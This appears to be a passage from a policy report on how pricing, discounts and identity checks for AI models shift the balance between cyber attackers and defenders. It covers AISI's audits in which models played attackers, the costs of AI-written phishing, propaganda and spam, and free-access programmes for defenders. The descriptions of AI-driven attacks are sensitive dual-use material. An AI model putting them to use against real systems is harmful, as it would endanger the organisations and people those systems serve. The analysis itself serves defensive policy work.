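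The study therefore suggests only that a tight spending cap may hinder some attack work more than it hinders incident investigation. Such a cap would not favour defenders who hunt for flaws, because they do much the same work as attackers and so they need large budgets too. The study's caps are also far tighter than the caps companies set. Anthropic's lowest standard monthly cap, $500, would cover almost 240 attempts at $2.10 each.

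### What defenders have paid

Two British government projects show what searching for flaws costs outside a benchmark. In July 2026 AISI published *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, an audit of the computer platform that its own researchers use. AISI's engineers had models play an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's files. They ran the audit on a separate test copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data.

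One model found a way to do it by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project, which used several models, cost less than £1,000. An attacker with the same model and access could have found the route for the same price, so the £150 is also an estimate of the cost of an attack.

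Unlike "The Last Ones", the platform had working alarms. A basic commercial system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Given those alerts, an attacker might have got in for £150, but perhaps only once.

The token bill left out the most expensive part of the work, which was the engineers' time. AISI's team also asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code. This method took the least effort to set up and produced the most warnings, but many of the problems it reported were minor, impossible to exploit or the result of deliberate choices. The most experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took up the most human time.

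The second project covered much more code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports on a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their published source code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One weakness let an outsider make a project's automated system run a program of their choice by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

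A finding is worth less than a fix, and some of these findings were already known or had other protections in place. The Centre says agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them. If an engineer's time cost £64 an hour (an invented figure), the £32 spent on tokens for each finding would pay for half an hour. Any finding that took longer than that to check and repair would cost more in staff time than in tokens, even at the full token price.

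The Centre's experience also counts against Breunig's view that cleverness brings no advantage. It found that many models did about equally well at scanning code and the best results came from dividing the work into narrow stages. One team had a series of agents check and challenge each other's findings before a person reviewed them. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to the model as leads. A defender with a good method may get more from £1,000 than an attacker who simply lets an agent run.

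### What else does an attacker have to pay for?

Token prices don't cover everything an attacker needs. Attackers must also find a way into the network, such as a stolen password, and avoid being caught. If they want money, they also have to sell what they steal or persuade the victim to pay. The tests on "The Last Ones" leave out all of this.

The clearest saving from AI is in skilled labour. Crosley cites a puzzle that took an expert about 12 hours and that GPT-5.5 solved in under 11 minutes for $1.73. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the expert's time would have cost about $1,200. A researcher at Anthropic used an AI model to turn the public details of a fix for the Chrome browser into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 in tokens.

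That researcher was an expert, but beginners need less and less help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says some people without technical training may still find installing and running a coding agent daunting, but that this obstacle is shrinking quickly, partly because chatbots can explain how. RAND also saw one model use a different model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore be cheaper to attack the second time.

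AI models seem to be improving more slowly at evading detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra raised the average success rate on finding and exploiting flaws from 85% to 100%, but it scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

An attack for money is worthwhile if the chance of being paid, multiplied by the payment, exceeds the cost of the tokens and everything else. Suppose the tokens cost $1,400, as in the April estimate for "The Last Ones", and a stolen login and the attacker's time cost another $3,500. With a 10% chance of being paid, the attacker needs a payment of at least $49,000 to break even on average. Doubling the token price raises that to $63,000, so some smaller victims might no longer be worth attacking.

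If the tokens cost $50, as in the fastest run on Zero Energy, and everything else stays the same, the attacker needs to expect $35,500. Doubling the token price raises that by only $500.

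## How would a price change what attackers and defenders do?

Raising the price of AI for everyone costs attackers and defenders about the same, unless one side depends more on extra tokens. A discount only for defenders can favor them much more, as long as most attackers can't get it. Neither has much effect on users with so much at stake that the token bill hardly matters.

These conclusions come from a simple spending model built for this report, which nobody has tested on real attackers. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. IAPS warns that developers can hardly justify or calibrate levels of differential access without rigorous threat models.

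### How much would a user spend?

Suppose that success at a task, such as finding a flaw, is worth *V* dollars to a user. The user pays *c* dollars per million tokens, buys *T* million tokens and succeeds with probability *p*(*T*). As in AISI's tests, every doubling of the tokens raises that probability by the same amount, *b*. The user picks the *T* that makes the expected gain as large as possible:

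expected gain = *V* × *p*(*T*) − *c* × *T*

An extra million tokens costs *c* and adds about *b* ÷ (*T* × ln 2) to the chance of success, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Each extra million therefore adds less than the one before. The user should stop when the next million would cost as much as the added chance is worth, which happens at

best *T* = *V* × *b* ÷ (*c* × ln 2)

Multiplying both sides by the price gives the total bill:

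total spending = *V* × *b* ÷ ln 2

The price has dropped out of the second formula. If it doubles, the user buys half as many tokens and spends the same amount.

AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million implies a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so 0.05 is a reasonable round figure for *b*. For *c*, the blended price on AISI's cyber ranges was about $0.85 per million. With those numbers, a user spends about 7% of what success is worth:

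| Value of success | Token spending | Tokens at $0.85 per million | Tokens at $1.70 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 | 8.5 million | 4.2 million |
| $1,000 | $72 | 85 million | 42 million |
| $10,000 | $720 | 850 million | 420 million |
| $100,000 | $7,200 | 8.5 billion | 4.2 billion |

In every row, doubling the price lowers the user's chance of success by five percentage points. If the success rate starts at 5% with 2 million tokens, the chance for the user with $1,000 at stake falls from about 32% to 27%. A volunteer with a fixed $72 grant would see the same drop, because they too could buy only half as many tokens.

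Some market data fit the prediction that token purchases fall in proportion as the price rises. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model use. When a host's price was 1% higher, customers bought about 1.1% fewer tokens from it. But some customers moved to a cheaper host, or OpenRouter's software moved them automatically, and Demirer and colleagues expect the response of the whole market to be substantially smaller.

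*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also finds that price has little effect on total demand. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists choose cheaper models. If doubling the price cut a user's tokens by only 29%, the user would lose 2.5 percentage points instead of five, but would spend 41% more. Neither study separates attackers from ordinary customers, so attackers may respond differently.

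### Who gives up?

A higher price can also stop a user from attempting a task at all. Most tasks have fixed costs besides tokens, such as a stolen login for an attacker or an engineer's time for a defender. Suppose these are $220 for the user with $1,000 at stake. A 32% chance of success is worth $320, which leaves $28 after the fixed costs and $72 of tokens. If the price doubles, spending the same $72 gives a 27% chance, and the user would lose $22 on average, so they don't start.

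The price increase hardly affects a user with $10,000 at stake and the same fixed costs. Even if they stopped at 100 million tokens, their expected gain would fall only from about $3,000 to $2,900.

Without fixed costs, the cut-off in this example is about $32. A user who values success at less than that won't find the attempt worthwhile, however many tokens they buy. Doubling the price doubles the cut-off to about $64, so raising the price works best at deterring people who gain little from each task, including attackers with thin margins.

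Unfortunately, some of the most useful defenders also gain little. *V* measures only what success is worth to the user. A volunteer who repairs a widely used library may prevent thousands of break-ins without earning anything, and someone who values finding a vulnerability at $20 would rationally buy no tokens. A discount can make up for some of the gap between private and public benefit.

Attackers differ just as widely. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) distinguishes states with large teams and secret tools from criminals, political activists and thrill seekers, many of whom have little skill. Lohn also cites published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation, which differ by a factor of a million. A price high enough to trouble a state would be far more than almost any small defender could afford.

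### Where the rule stops holding

The rule that every doubling of tokens adds five points can't hold for ever. In the example above, it puts the chance of success at zero with 1 million tokens and at 100% with about a trillion. AISI's evidence covers up to 50 million tokens on single tasks and 100 million on its ranges. For the user with $100,000 at stake, the formula gives a budget of 8.5 billion tokens, 85 times the most that AISI's evidence covers.

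Suppose an attacker expects to make $100,000 from a break-in and gains nothing from tokens beyond 100 million. At $0.85 per million, they would buy 100 million tokens for $85. They would not buy fewer until the price rose to about $72 per million. Price therefore hardly restrains this attacker.

Extra tokens also don't help once an AI model succeeds on every attempt, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 of its attempts on AISI's Zero Energy range. A moderately higher price would then raise the attacker's costs without making the attack less likely to succeed.

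At the other extreme, no budget is large enough if the model isn't capable enough. The programmer antirez, in a reply to Breunig, argues that repeated attempts explore different paths through a program until they have covered all those the model would treat as meaningful. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence, and he gives a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system as an example. If he's right, a defender with a weak model would gain more from access to a better one than from a discount on the one they have.

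When everyone has reached such a limit, neither side can rely on having the better tool. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that the outcome may then depend mostly on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. Its example is that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped design.

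### One price or two?

Each time a company doubles its price for everyone, attackers and defenders each lose their own value of *b*. The increase helps defenders if *b* is 8 points for attackers and 3 for defenders, and helps attackers if those figures are reversed.

Nobody has measured *b* well enough to say which is more common. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on the model. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defence gains more from automation, because attackers need creative deception and AI is better at recognising patterns. If that also means defenders gain more from each doubling, a higher price would hurt them more than attackers. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise lists the growing cost of running the best models among developments that may favour attackers.

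A general price increase tends to favour whichever side is already ahead, because an equal loss in percentage points is proportionally larger for the side that is behind. In the earlier example, defenders were ahead, so an equal loss raised the ratio of defenders to attackers. But if defenders start at 10% and attackers at 40%, taking five points from each lowers the ratio from 0.25 to 0.14.

Users can also get around a higher price by letting a cheaper model work for longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how long chains of reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model. And AI companies have commercial reasons to keep prices down. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets the simple per-token price they charge software developers as a sign that they put growth ahead of short-term profit.

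Charging the two sides different prices avoids the problem. A 90% discount lets a defender buy ten times as many tokens for the same money. Ten is 2 multiplied by itself about 3.3 times, so the discount is worth 3.3 doublings, or about 17 percentage points. The table compares the designs, in percentage points, assuming that *b* is 5 for both sides:

| Price change | Attackers | Defenders | Shift towards defenders |
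|---|---|---|---|
| Price doubles for everyone | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Price falls by 90% for everyone | +16.6 | +16.6 | 0 |
| Only defenders get 90% off | 0 | +16.6 | 16.6 |
| Price doubles, and only defenders get 90% off the new price | −5.0 | +11.6 | 16.6 |

The shift depends only on how much more attackers pay than defenders, so a company could fund the defenders' discount by charging other customers more, and the shift would be no weaker. But any defender who failed the identity check would then pay double.

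Few defenders would gain the full 17 points. A defender with $100 at stake would buy 85 million tokens instead of 8.5 million, still within the range AISI has tested, and their chance of success would rise from about 15% to 32%. The tokens would cost them $7, which is $65 less than the company usually charges. A defender with $1,000 at stake already buys 85 million tokens at full price. If the gains stop at 100 million, the discount would add only about one point to that defender's chance of success and would mainly cut their bill.

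This supports IAPS's view that a discount does more for organisations that are short of money than for large software makers.

### What do sorting errors cost?

So far, every defender has received the discount and no attacker has. In practice, some attackers would pass the check and some defenders would fail it or never apply. The shift then becomes

shift = 16.6 × (share of defenders with the discount − share of attackers with the discount)

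Suppose that 70% of defenders and 20% of attackers get the discount. Defenders gain 11.6 points on average and attackers gain 3.3, so the balance shifts towards defenders by 8.3 points, half the shift if every defender and no attacker got the discount. If 50% of defenders and 40% of attackers get it, the shift is less than two points. There is no shift if the shares are equal, and the balance shifts towards attackers if a larger share of them than of defenders gets the discount.

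These averages give every mistake equal weight, but some defenders need the discount far more than others, and they are probably more likely to miss out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts organisations with lagging security with firms willing to spend heavily on the best defences. The leading firms have staff who can fill in an application, but by the reasoning above they gain the least from the discount. A scheme that reached 70% of defenders could achieve very little if the other 30% were the ones who needed it.

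The attackers with the most at stake have little reason to cheat for a discount. An attacker who expects to make $100,000 from an attack would save only $76.50 on a run of 100 million tokens, which hardly justifies setting up a false company. They might still set one up to get a model that the AI company doesn't sell to the public. A poorer attacker who runs hundreds of small jobs has a stronger reason to want the discount.

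### The full price of an attack

An attacker who uses a closed model risks more than money. The company can see the account, the payment and the requests, and it may pass them to the police. The full price of a token is therefore the money plus the risk that someone identifies the user:

full price = token price + (chance of identification × loss if identified)

with the price and the chance both measured per million tokens. Suppose an attacker believes that every million tokens carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of identification, and would pay $500,000 to avoid the consequences. The risk adds $5 to the token price of $0.85, so the full price is $5.85, almost seven times as high. By the spending model, that costs the attacker about 14 percentage points. With $1,000 at stake, they would use 12 million tokens instead of 85 million.

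To achieve the same effect through price alone, the company would have to charge everyone $5.85, and defenders would lose 14 points too. The risk of identification falls mostly on attackers, even if the company doesn't know which customers are attackers. Honest users have far less to fear, though a security researcher could still lose their account over a false alarm.

The risk also remains when tokens become cheaper, so a price cut for everyone would mostly help defenders. If the token price fell by 90%, to 8.5 cents, a defender who ignored the risk would gain 17 points. An attacker would gain one point, because the attacker's full price would fall only from $5.85 to about $5.09.

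Verified access may strengthen this effect. To get the discount, an attacker has to give the company a name, documents and perhaps an employer, any of which could help investigators later. Some attackers who could pass the check may therefore not try.

The figures of 1 in 100,000 and $500,000 are invented, and the true ones must vary enormously. Lohn notes that many cybercriminals live in countries that protect them from foreign police, and that states run deniable networks for their attacks. These attackers may lose almost nothing if they are identified, so their full price would be little more than the token price. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately or borrows someone else's account also avoids most of the risk of being identified.

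### When prices fall for everyone

Most price changes that attackers and defenders face are unrelated to security policy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by about 70% a year. The fall comes from new models, as companies rarely change the price of existing ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices have fallen roughly 600-fold since 2020, but with no clear downward trend for the most expensive models.

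If prices fall 70% a year, the same budget buys 3.3 times as many tokens after a year, which adds nearly 9 points for each side in the spending model. After about 23 months, attackers paying full price would pay what defenders initially paid with the discount. Defenders who kept the discount would then pay a tenth of the new full price.

The spending model treats each side separately, so it can't show what happens when both search the same software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. They count the "zero days", meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, up to a maximum of *N* each, then on average

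zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The fraction (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the attacker and the defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. As both keep searching, the defender eventually finds so many flaws that few remain for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones can cover all of it.

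In this model, better search tools count as extra effort, and a lower price works the same way. If cheaper tokens let each side find 4 flaws instead of 2, the attacker's zero days rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If they let each side find 10 instead of 5, the zero days fall from 2.5 to none. Lower prices for everyone may therefore increase the danger to a neglected program but reduce it for one that its makers have already searched thoroughly.

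A discount can help defenders get past the dangerous stage. Suppose attackers go from finding 2 flaws to finding 4, as before, but a discount takes defenders from 2 to 8. Attackers then have 0.8 zero days, half as many as at the start.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and that no new flaws appear. In AISI's tests, success rose much more slowly than token use, so halving the price may move both sides only a short way down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern.

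The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is doubtful when both use the same AI model. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case where both always find them in the same order, a defender who searched as hard as the attacker would leave no zero days. This is a reason to sell defenders the same model that attackers use, even at the same price.

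New flaws are a more serious difficulty, because developers keep changing their software. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies repeated testing and repair of AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any list of flaws. It proves that a defender eventually repairs every flaw on an unchanging list if each remaining flaw has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round, the repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 10 flaws and a 10% chance per round, 53 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having repaired them all. If cheaper tokens raised the chance to 20%, 27 rounds would be enough.

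When the list of flaws keeps growing, the defender can still fix each flaw in time but may never reach a moment when none is open. Falling prices could also make the list grow faster, since developers can use the same tokens to write code as to search it. Similarly, Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful long-run result holds only if defenders find most of their flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

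## Does charging stop mass abuse better than a single attack?

Charging works best against abuse that needs a huge number of attempts, each worth almost nothing. Advertising spam is the clearest case. A charge of less than a thousandth of a cent per message would have wiped out one large campaign's revenue. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or passwords, earn at least 10,000 times as much per message, so phishers can afford a much higher price. Someone who wants only a few dangerous answers about biology would hardly notice the price.

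### A price for email

Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a spammer can profit even if nearly everyone ignores the message. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's computer would check the answer and discard any email without a correct one. Dwork and Naor decided against charging money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp.

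The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve but easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work each one takes. In one of their examples, the computer must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36 = 23 + 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes at least about 1,000 multiplications when the prime has 1,024 binary digits.

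If each puzzle takes 10 seconds, someone who sends ten emails a day uses less than two minutes of computing time a day. A spammer with one computer would need 116 days to send a million emails.

Even this first proposal made sending easier for some people than for others. Trusted agents would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and could sell cheap bulk mailings to senders such as conference organisers. Recipients could also list friends whose emails needed no puzzle.

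### Why a single price failed

In their 2004 paper *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton calculated how long a proof-of-work puzzle would have to take if every email sender faced the same one. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

Spam can be made unprofitable by requiring a computer to solve a puzzle before it sends each email. One estimate of how long the puzzle must take put the cost of owning and running a computer at about $1 a day, and assumed that the spammer wanted to earn another $1 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid spammers 0.1 cents per email and might do so again. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in the necessary $2, so the puzzle has to stop each computer from sending more than that in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take about 43 seconds.

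A limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times what the average honest sender needs. But spammers would buy fast computers, which might solve the puzzles four times as quickly as ordinary ones. That reduces the margin from 33 to about 8.

Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who hijack a million computers and pay nothing for them. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day, the puzzles would have to limit each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and the average legitimate sender's computer would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its 60 emails.

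Many honest senders also need to send more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have blocked some of the email from 0.6% to 1.6% of them. An hourly limit is more realistic, because many people switch on their computer just before they write. It would have affected 5% to 13% of customers. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

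A single price could still drive out the least profitable spam. One of the two authors later wrote in a mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, that such a price would never do more than that.

### A price that depends on reputation

In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that the amount of computing required to send an email should depend on how the sender has behaved. More than 95% of the email from previously unknown addresses was spam or otherwise malicious, so they proposed requiring the most computing from newcomers. In the simpler of their two models, a new sender must do 350 seconds of computing per email. After 14 emails without a spam alert, the requirement drops to 10 seconds. A single alert raises it to 350 seconds again for the next 14 emails.

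Suppose the spam filter wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. The chance that it flagged at least one of an honest sender's last 14 emails is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. An honest sender therefore spends 350 seconds on 13% of emails and 10 seconds on the rest, or about 55 seconds on average. Liu and Camp's simulation gave an average of 52 seconds. If the filter catches 99% of spam, a spammer spends 350 seconds on almost every email.

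Even a filter that good makes mistakes, so requiring proof of work for suspected spam may be better than deleting it. An honest sender would probably rather lose six minutes of computing time than an important email. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, similarly proposed requiring proof of work only for email that looks like spam.

Liu and Camp's rule also has some effect with a much worse filter. If the filter caught only 5% of spam, a spammer would still have a 51% chance of an alert in the last 14 emails. They would spend 184 seconds per email on average, more than three times as long as an honest sender, though only about half of what Laurie and Clayton thought necessary. The filter has many chances to catch bulk senders, but someone who needs to send only one harmful email spends 350 seconds just once.

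An AI company could likewise charge new customers more until they build a good record. This would slow down a spammer who keeps opening new accounts, but it would also hold back honest newcomers, as Anthropic's spending tiers do.

### What one spam campaign earned

In 2008, a team of computer scientists measured how much money spam made. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 348 million of these messages for an online pharmacy. They brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total:

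revenue per message = $2,731.88 ÷ 347,590,389 = $0.0000079

A charge of 0.0008 cents per message would have taken all of the spammer's revenue. An honest sender of 60 emails a day would have paid about 17 cents a year.

Laurie and Clayton reached a gloomier conclusion partly because they allowed for revenue of 0.1 cents per email, more than 100 times what this campaign earned. They also assumed that sending email would require computing time, which spammers can steal, rather than a fee. The Storm estimate is rough because it is based on 28 sales, and spam for a different product might earn much more.

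The same charge would have done little to stop Storm from spreading. In another campaign, the network sent fake greeting cards to get people to install its software. About 84 million messages led to 316 installations, or one for every 265,000 messages. At 0.0008 cents per message, the charge would have added only about $2 to the cost of hijacking each computer. A criminal with a more profitable use for the computer than pharmacy spam might pay that.

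### Propaganda written with AI

A language model makes messages cheaper to write, whether or not they become cheaper to send. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much this could save people who spread propaganda on social media. Without AI, each post costs the writer's hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts they write in an hour, *L*. From reports on Russian operations, Musser puts this at 44 cents on average. With AI, a person checks the model's drafts and rejects the bad ones:

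cost per usable post = (*w* ÷ (*α* × *L*) + *IC*) ÷ *p*

Here *α* is how many times faster a person can produce and check a draft with the model than write a post without it, *IC* is the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use.

If *α* is 6, the middle of Musser's range, a person's work on each draft costs 7.3 cents, and running the model adds about 1 cent. If 75% of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 11 cents, 33 cents less than one written by a person. That saves $3.3 million on 10 million posts. Musser's average estimate of the savings for a campaign of that size is about $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

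Most of the remaining cost is labour. Doubling the price of the model would raise the cost of a post only from 11 cents to 12. The model's price would have to rise about 26-fold before human writers became cheaper. If the model worked without human checking, each post would cost about 1 cent, and even a tenfold price increase would leave the model far cheaper than a person.

Musser also examines what happens if the AI company monitors its customers and closes propagandists' accounts. Let *λ* be the chance that the company detects each draft, and *P* the cost of getting a new account, which Musser puts at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. The expected penalty per usable post is then *P* × *λ* ÷ *p*. This is less than 1 cent if the company detects 0.1% of drafts, and 36 cents, which cancels the saving, if it detects 4%. In Musser's full calculation, the propagandist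 also goes back to human writers at a detection rate of about 4%.

At a detection rate of only 0.1%, a campaign of 10 million usable posts would be caught about 13,000 times, while someone who needed only ten answers would have a 99% chance of never being caught.

The penalties matter much less if propagandists can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Suppose 75% of the closed model's drafts are usable, compared with 67.5% of the open model's. A usable post then costs 11.1 cents with the closed model and 12.3 cents with the open one. Propagandists will switch once penalties or a price increase add more than that 1.2-cent difference, so these measures can add at most about $123,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Musser likewise finds that the most penalties can add is less than $250,000 when the open model is 90% as reliable and both models produce usable drafts more than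 half the time.

These figures cover only the writing. Musser notes that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more, so the price of AI may be an even smaller part of the total.

### Phishing and fraud

Phishing needs far fewer messages than spam because each one can earn much more. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, tested personalised emails on 101 volunteers. An AI agent searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email to match. About 54% of the people who got these emails clicked the link, the same as for emails by human experts. Ordinary phishing emails got 12%. The expected revenue is:

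revenue per email = click rate × chance that a click brings in money × payoff

Heiding and colleagues use a payoff of $136 and a middle estimate of 2.35% for the chance that a click brings in money. An AI-written email is then worth about $1.72 to the attacker. Their low and high estimates, 0.6% and 7.9%, put its value at 44 cents and $5.78. The email costs about 5 cents to produce, plus a minute of the attacker's time. Even on the low estimate, the 5-cent production cost would have to rise almost ninefold to equal the revenue.

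Building the tool costs more than running it. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building it takes 260 hours, worth about $16,000. On their middle estimate, the attacker must target about 9,900 people to recover that cost, and the emails would cost only about $500.

The 54% click rate is probably too high for a real attack, because the volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Personalised AI emails got a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for personalised emails written by a human expert. With Heiding and colleagues' payoff figures, a 10% click rate makes each email worth between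 $0.08 and $1.07.

The AI personalisation cost less than 3 cents per email. The extra clicks it brought were worth about 19 cents per email on the middle estimate and 5 cents on the low one. Doubling the cost would therefore make personalisation unprofitable only on the low estimate. But no AI company could have doubled that cost, because Czybik and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own equipment.

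Higher prices could also hurt defenders more than phishers. Heiding and colleagues found that an AI model could recognise phishing with 97% accuracy and no false alarms in a test of 381 emails. Screening costs 0.3 to 0.9 cents per email, but defenders have to screen legitimate emails too. If one email in 100 is phishing, they pay 30 to 90 cents for each phishing email they receive, while the attacker pays 5 cents to write it. Doubling both prices would cost the defender at least 30 cents more per phishing email and the attacker 5 cents more. A discount for email security could therefore be more useful than a higher price for everyone.

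Large fraud operations have even less reason to worry about AI prices. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found that scams linked by payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams. At 5 cents each, the difference would pay for about 50 million phishing emails. The figures don't show that AI caused the difference, since bigger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools.

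The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that scams linked to AI vendors received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for other scams. They had about nine times as many daily transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue. If both kinds of scam last equally long, AI may be helping fraudsters reach more victims rather than take more from each one.

### When a few answers are enough

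Heiding and colleagues leave spies and saboteurs out of their calculation because these attackers aren't motivated by money. Someone who plans to spread a disease isn't either, and might need only a few answers, perhaps to solve a problem that has held up their laboratory work.

Suppose an attacker asks 100 questions of 500 tokens each and gets answers of 1,000 tokens each. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, that costs $4.40. If Anthropic raised its prices a hundredfold, the same questions would cost $440, which is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford a laboratory. A biology student who asked as many questions every day would pay $440 a day.

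Charging per message can deter spammers because they need to send far more messages than honest senders and earn less from each one. But a dangerous biologist may need no more answers from an AI than a student does and be willing to pay much more for them, in which case raising the price would keep out the student first.

An identity check can work better than charging because it doesn't depend on how much someone asks or can pay. Relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and many of them work for a university or company that can vouch for them. An attacker would also have to risk being identified before getting the first answer. But the check has to be much more reliable than a spam filter. A filter that misses 5% of spam still prevents most of the harm, while a single attacker who passes the identity check may cause a disaster.

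AI companies have mainly relied on blocking and vetting to prevent biological misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added automatic filters to block detailed help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, with exceptions for vetted users. OpenAI introduced similar protections for its ChatGPT agent that July, including refusals, constant monitoring and account bans. Anthropic still combines blocking and vetting in how it sells Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

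The table compares these harms with a break-in at a single company:

| Harm | Volume needed | Gain per attempt | Does price stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spam | Hundreds of millions of messages | About $0.000008 | Yes, if spammers have to pay with their own money |
| Propaganda | Millions of posts | About 33 cents saved per post | Only after a rise of about 26-fold, and less if an open-weight model is available |
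| AI-written phishing | Thousands of emails | 8 cents to $5.78 | Rarely |
| Break-in at one company | A few attempts | Potentially thousands of dollars | Hardly ever |
| Biological attack | Perhaps a few answers | Not mainly financial | No |

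## Who gets cheap or free access today?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised defenders up to $1.15 billion in support, almost all of it as use of their own models. One OpenAI programme for essential services accounts for $1 billion of that. The two companies decide who qualifies, though the US government has a say in Anthropic's most sensitive cases. Organisations in the United States generally get priority.

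### From $10 million to $1 billion

OpenAI made its first grants for AI in computer security through a $1 million programme. On 5 February 2026 it added $10 million in credits when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets users who pass an identity check do security work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise interrupt. OpenAI wanted to give the credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A small utility with no security staff would have struggled to show such a record.

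Anthropic followed on 7 April with a larger commitment of up to $100 million in credits for a select group. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't sell to the public, to partners including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Split equally among the roughly 50 organisations, the full amount would be $2 million each, enough for about 4,700 runs of 100 million tokens at the rough $425 per run estimated earlier.

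Google and Microsoft were partners in the project and also sales channels for the model, because participants could use it through either company's cloud service.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, this time including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a small town's water company would.

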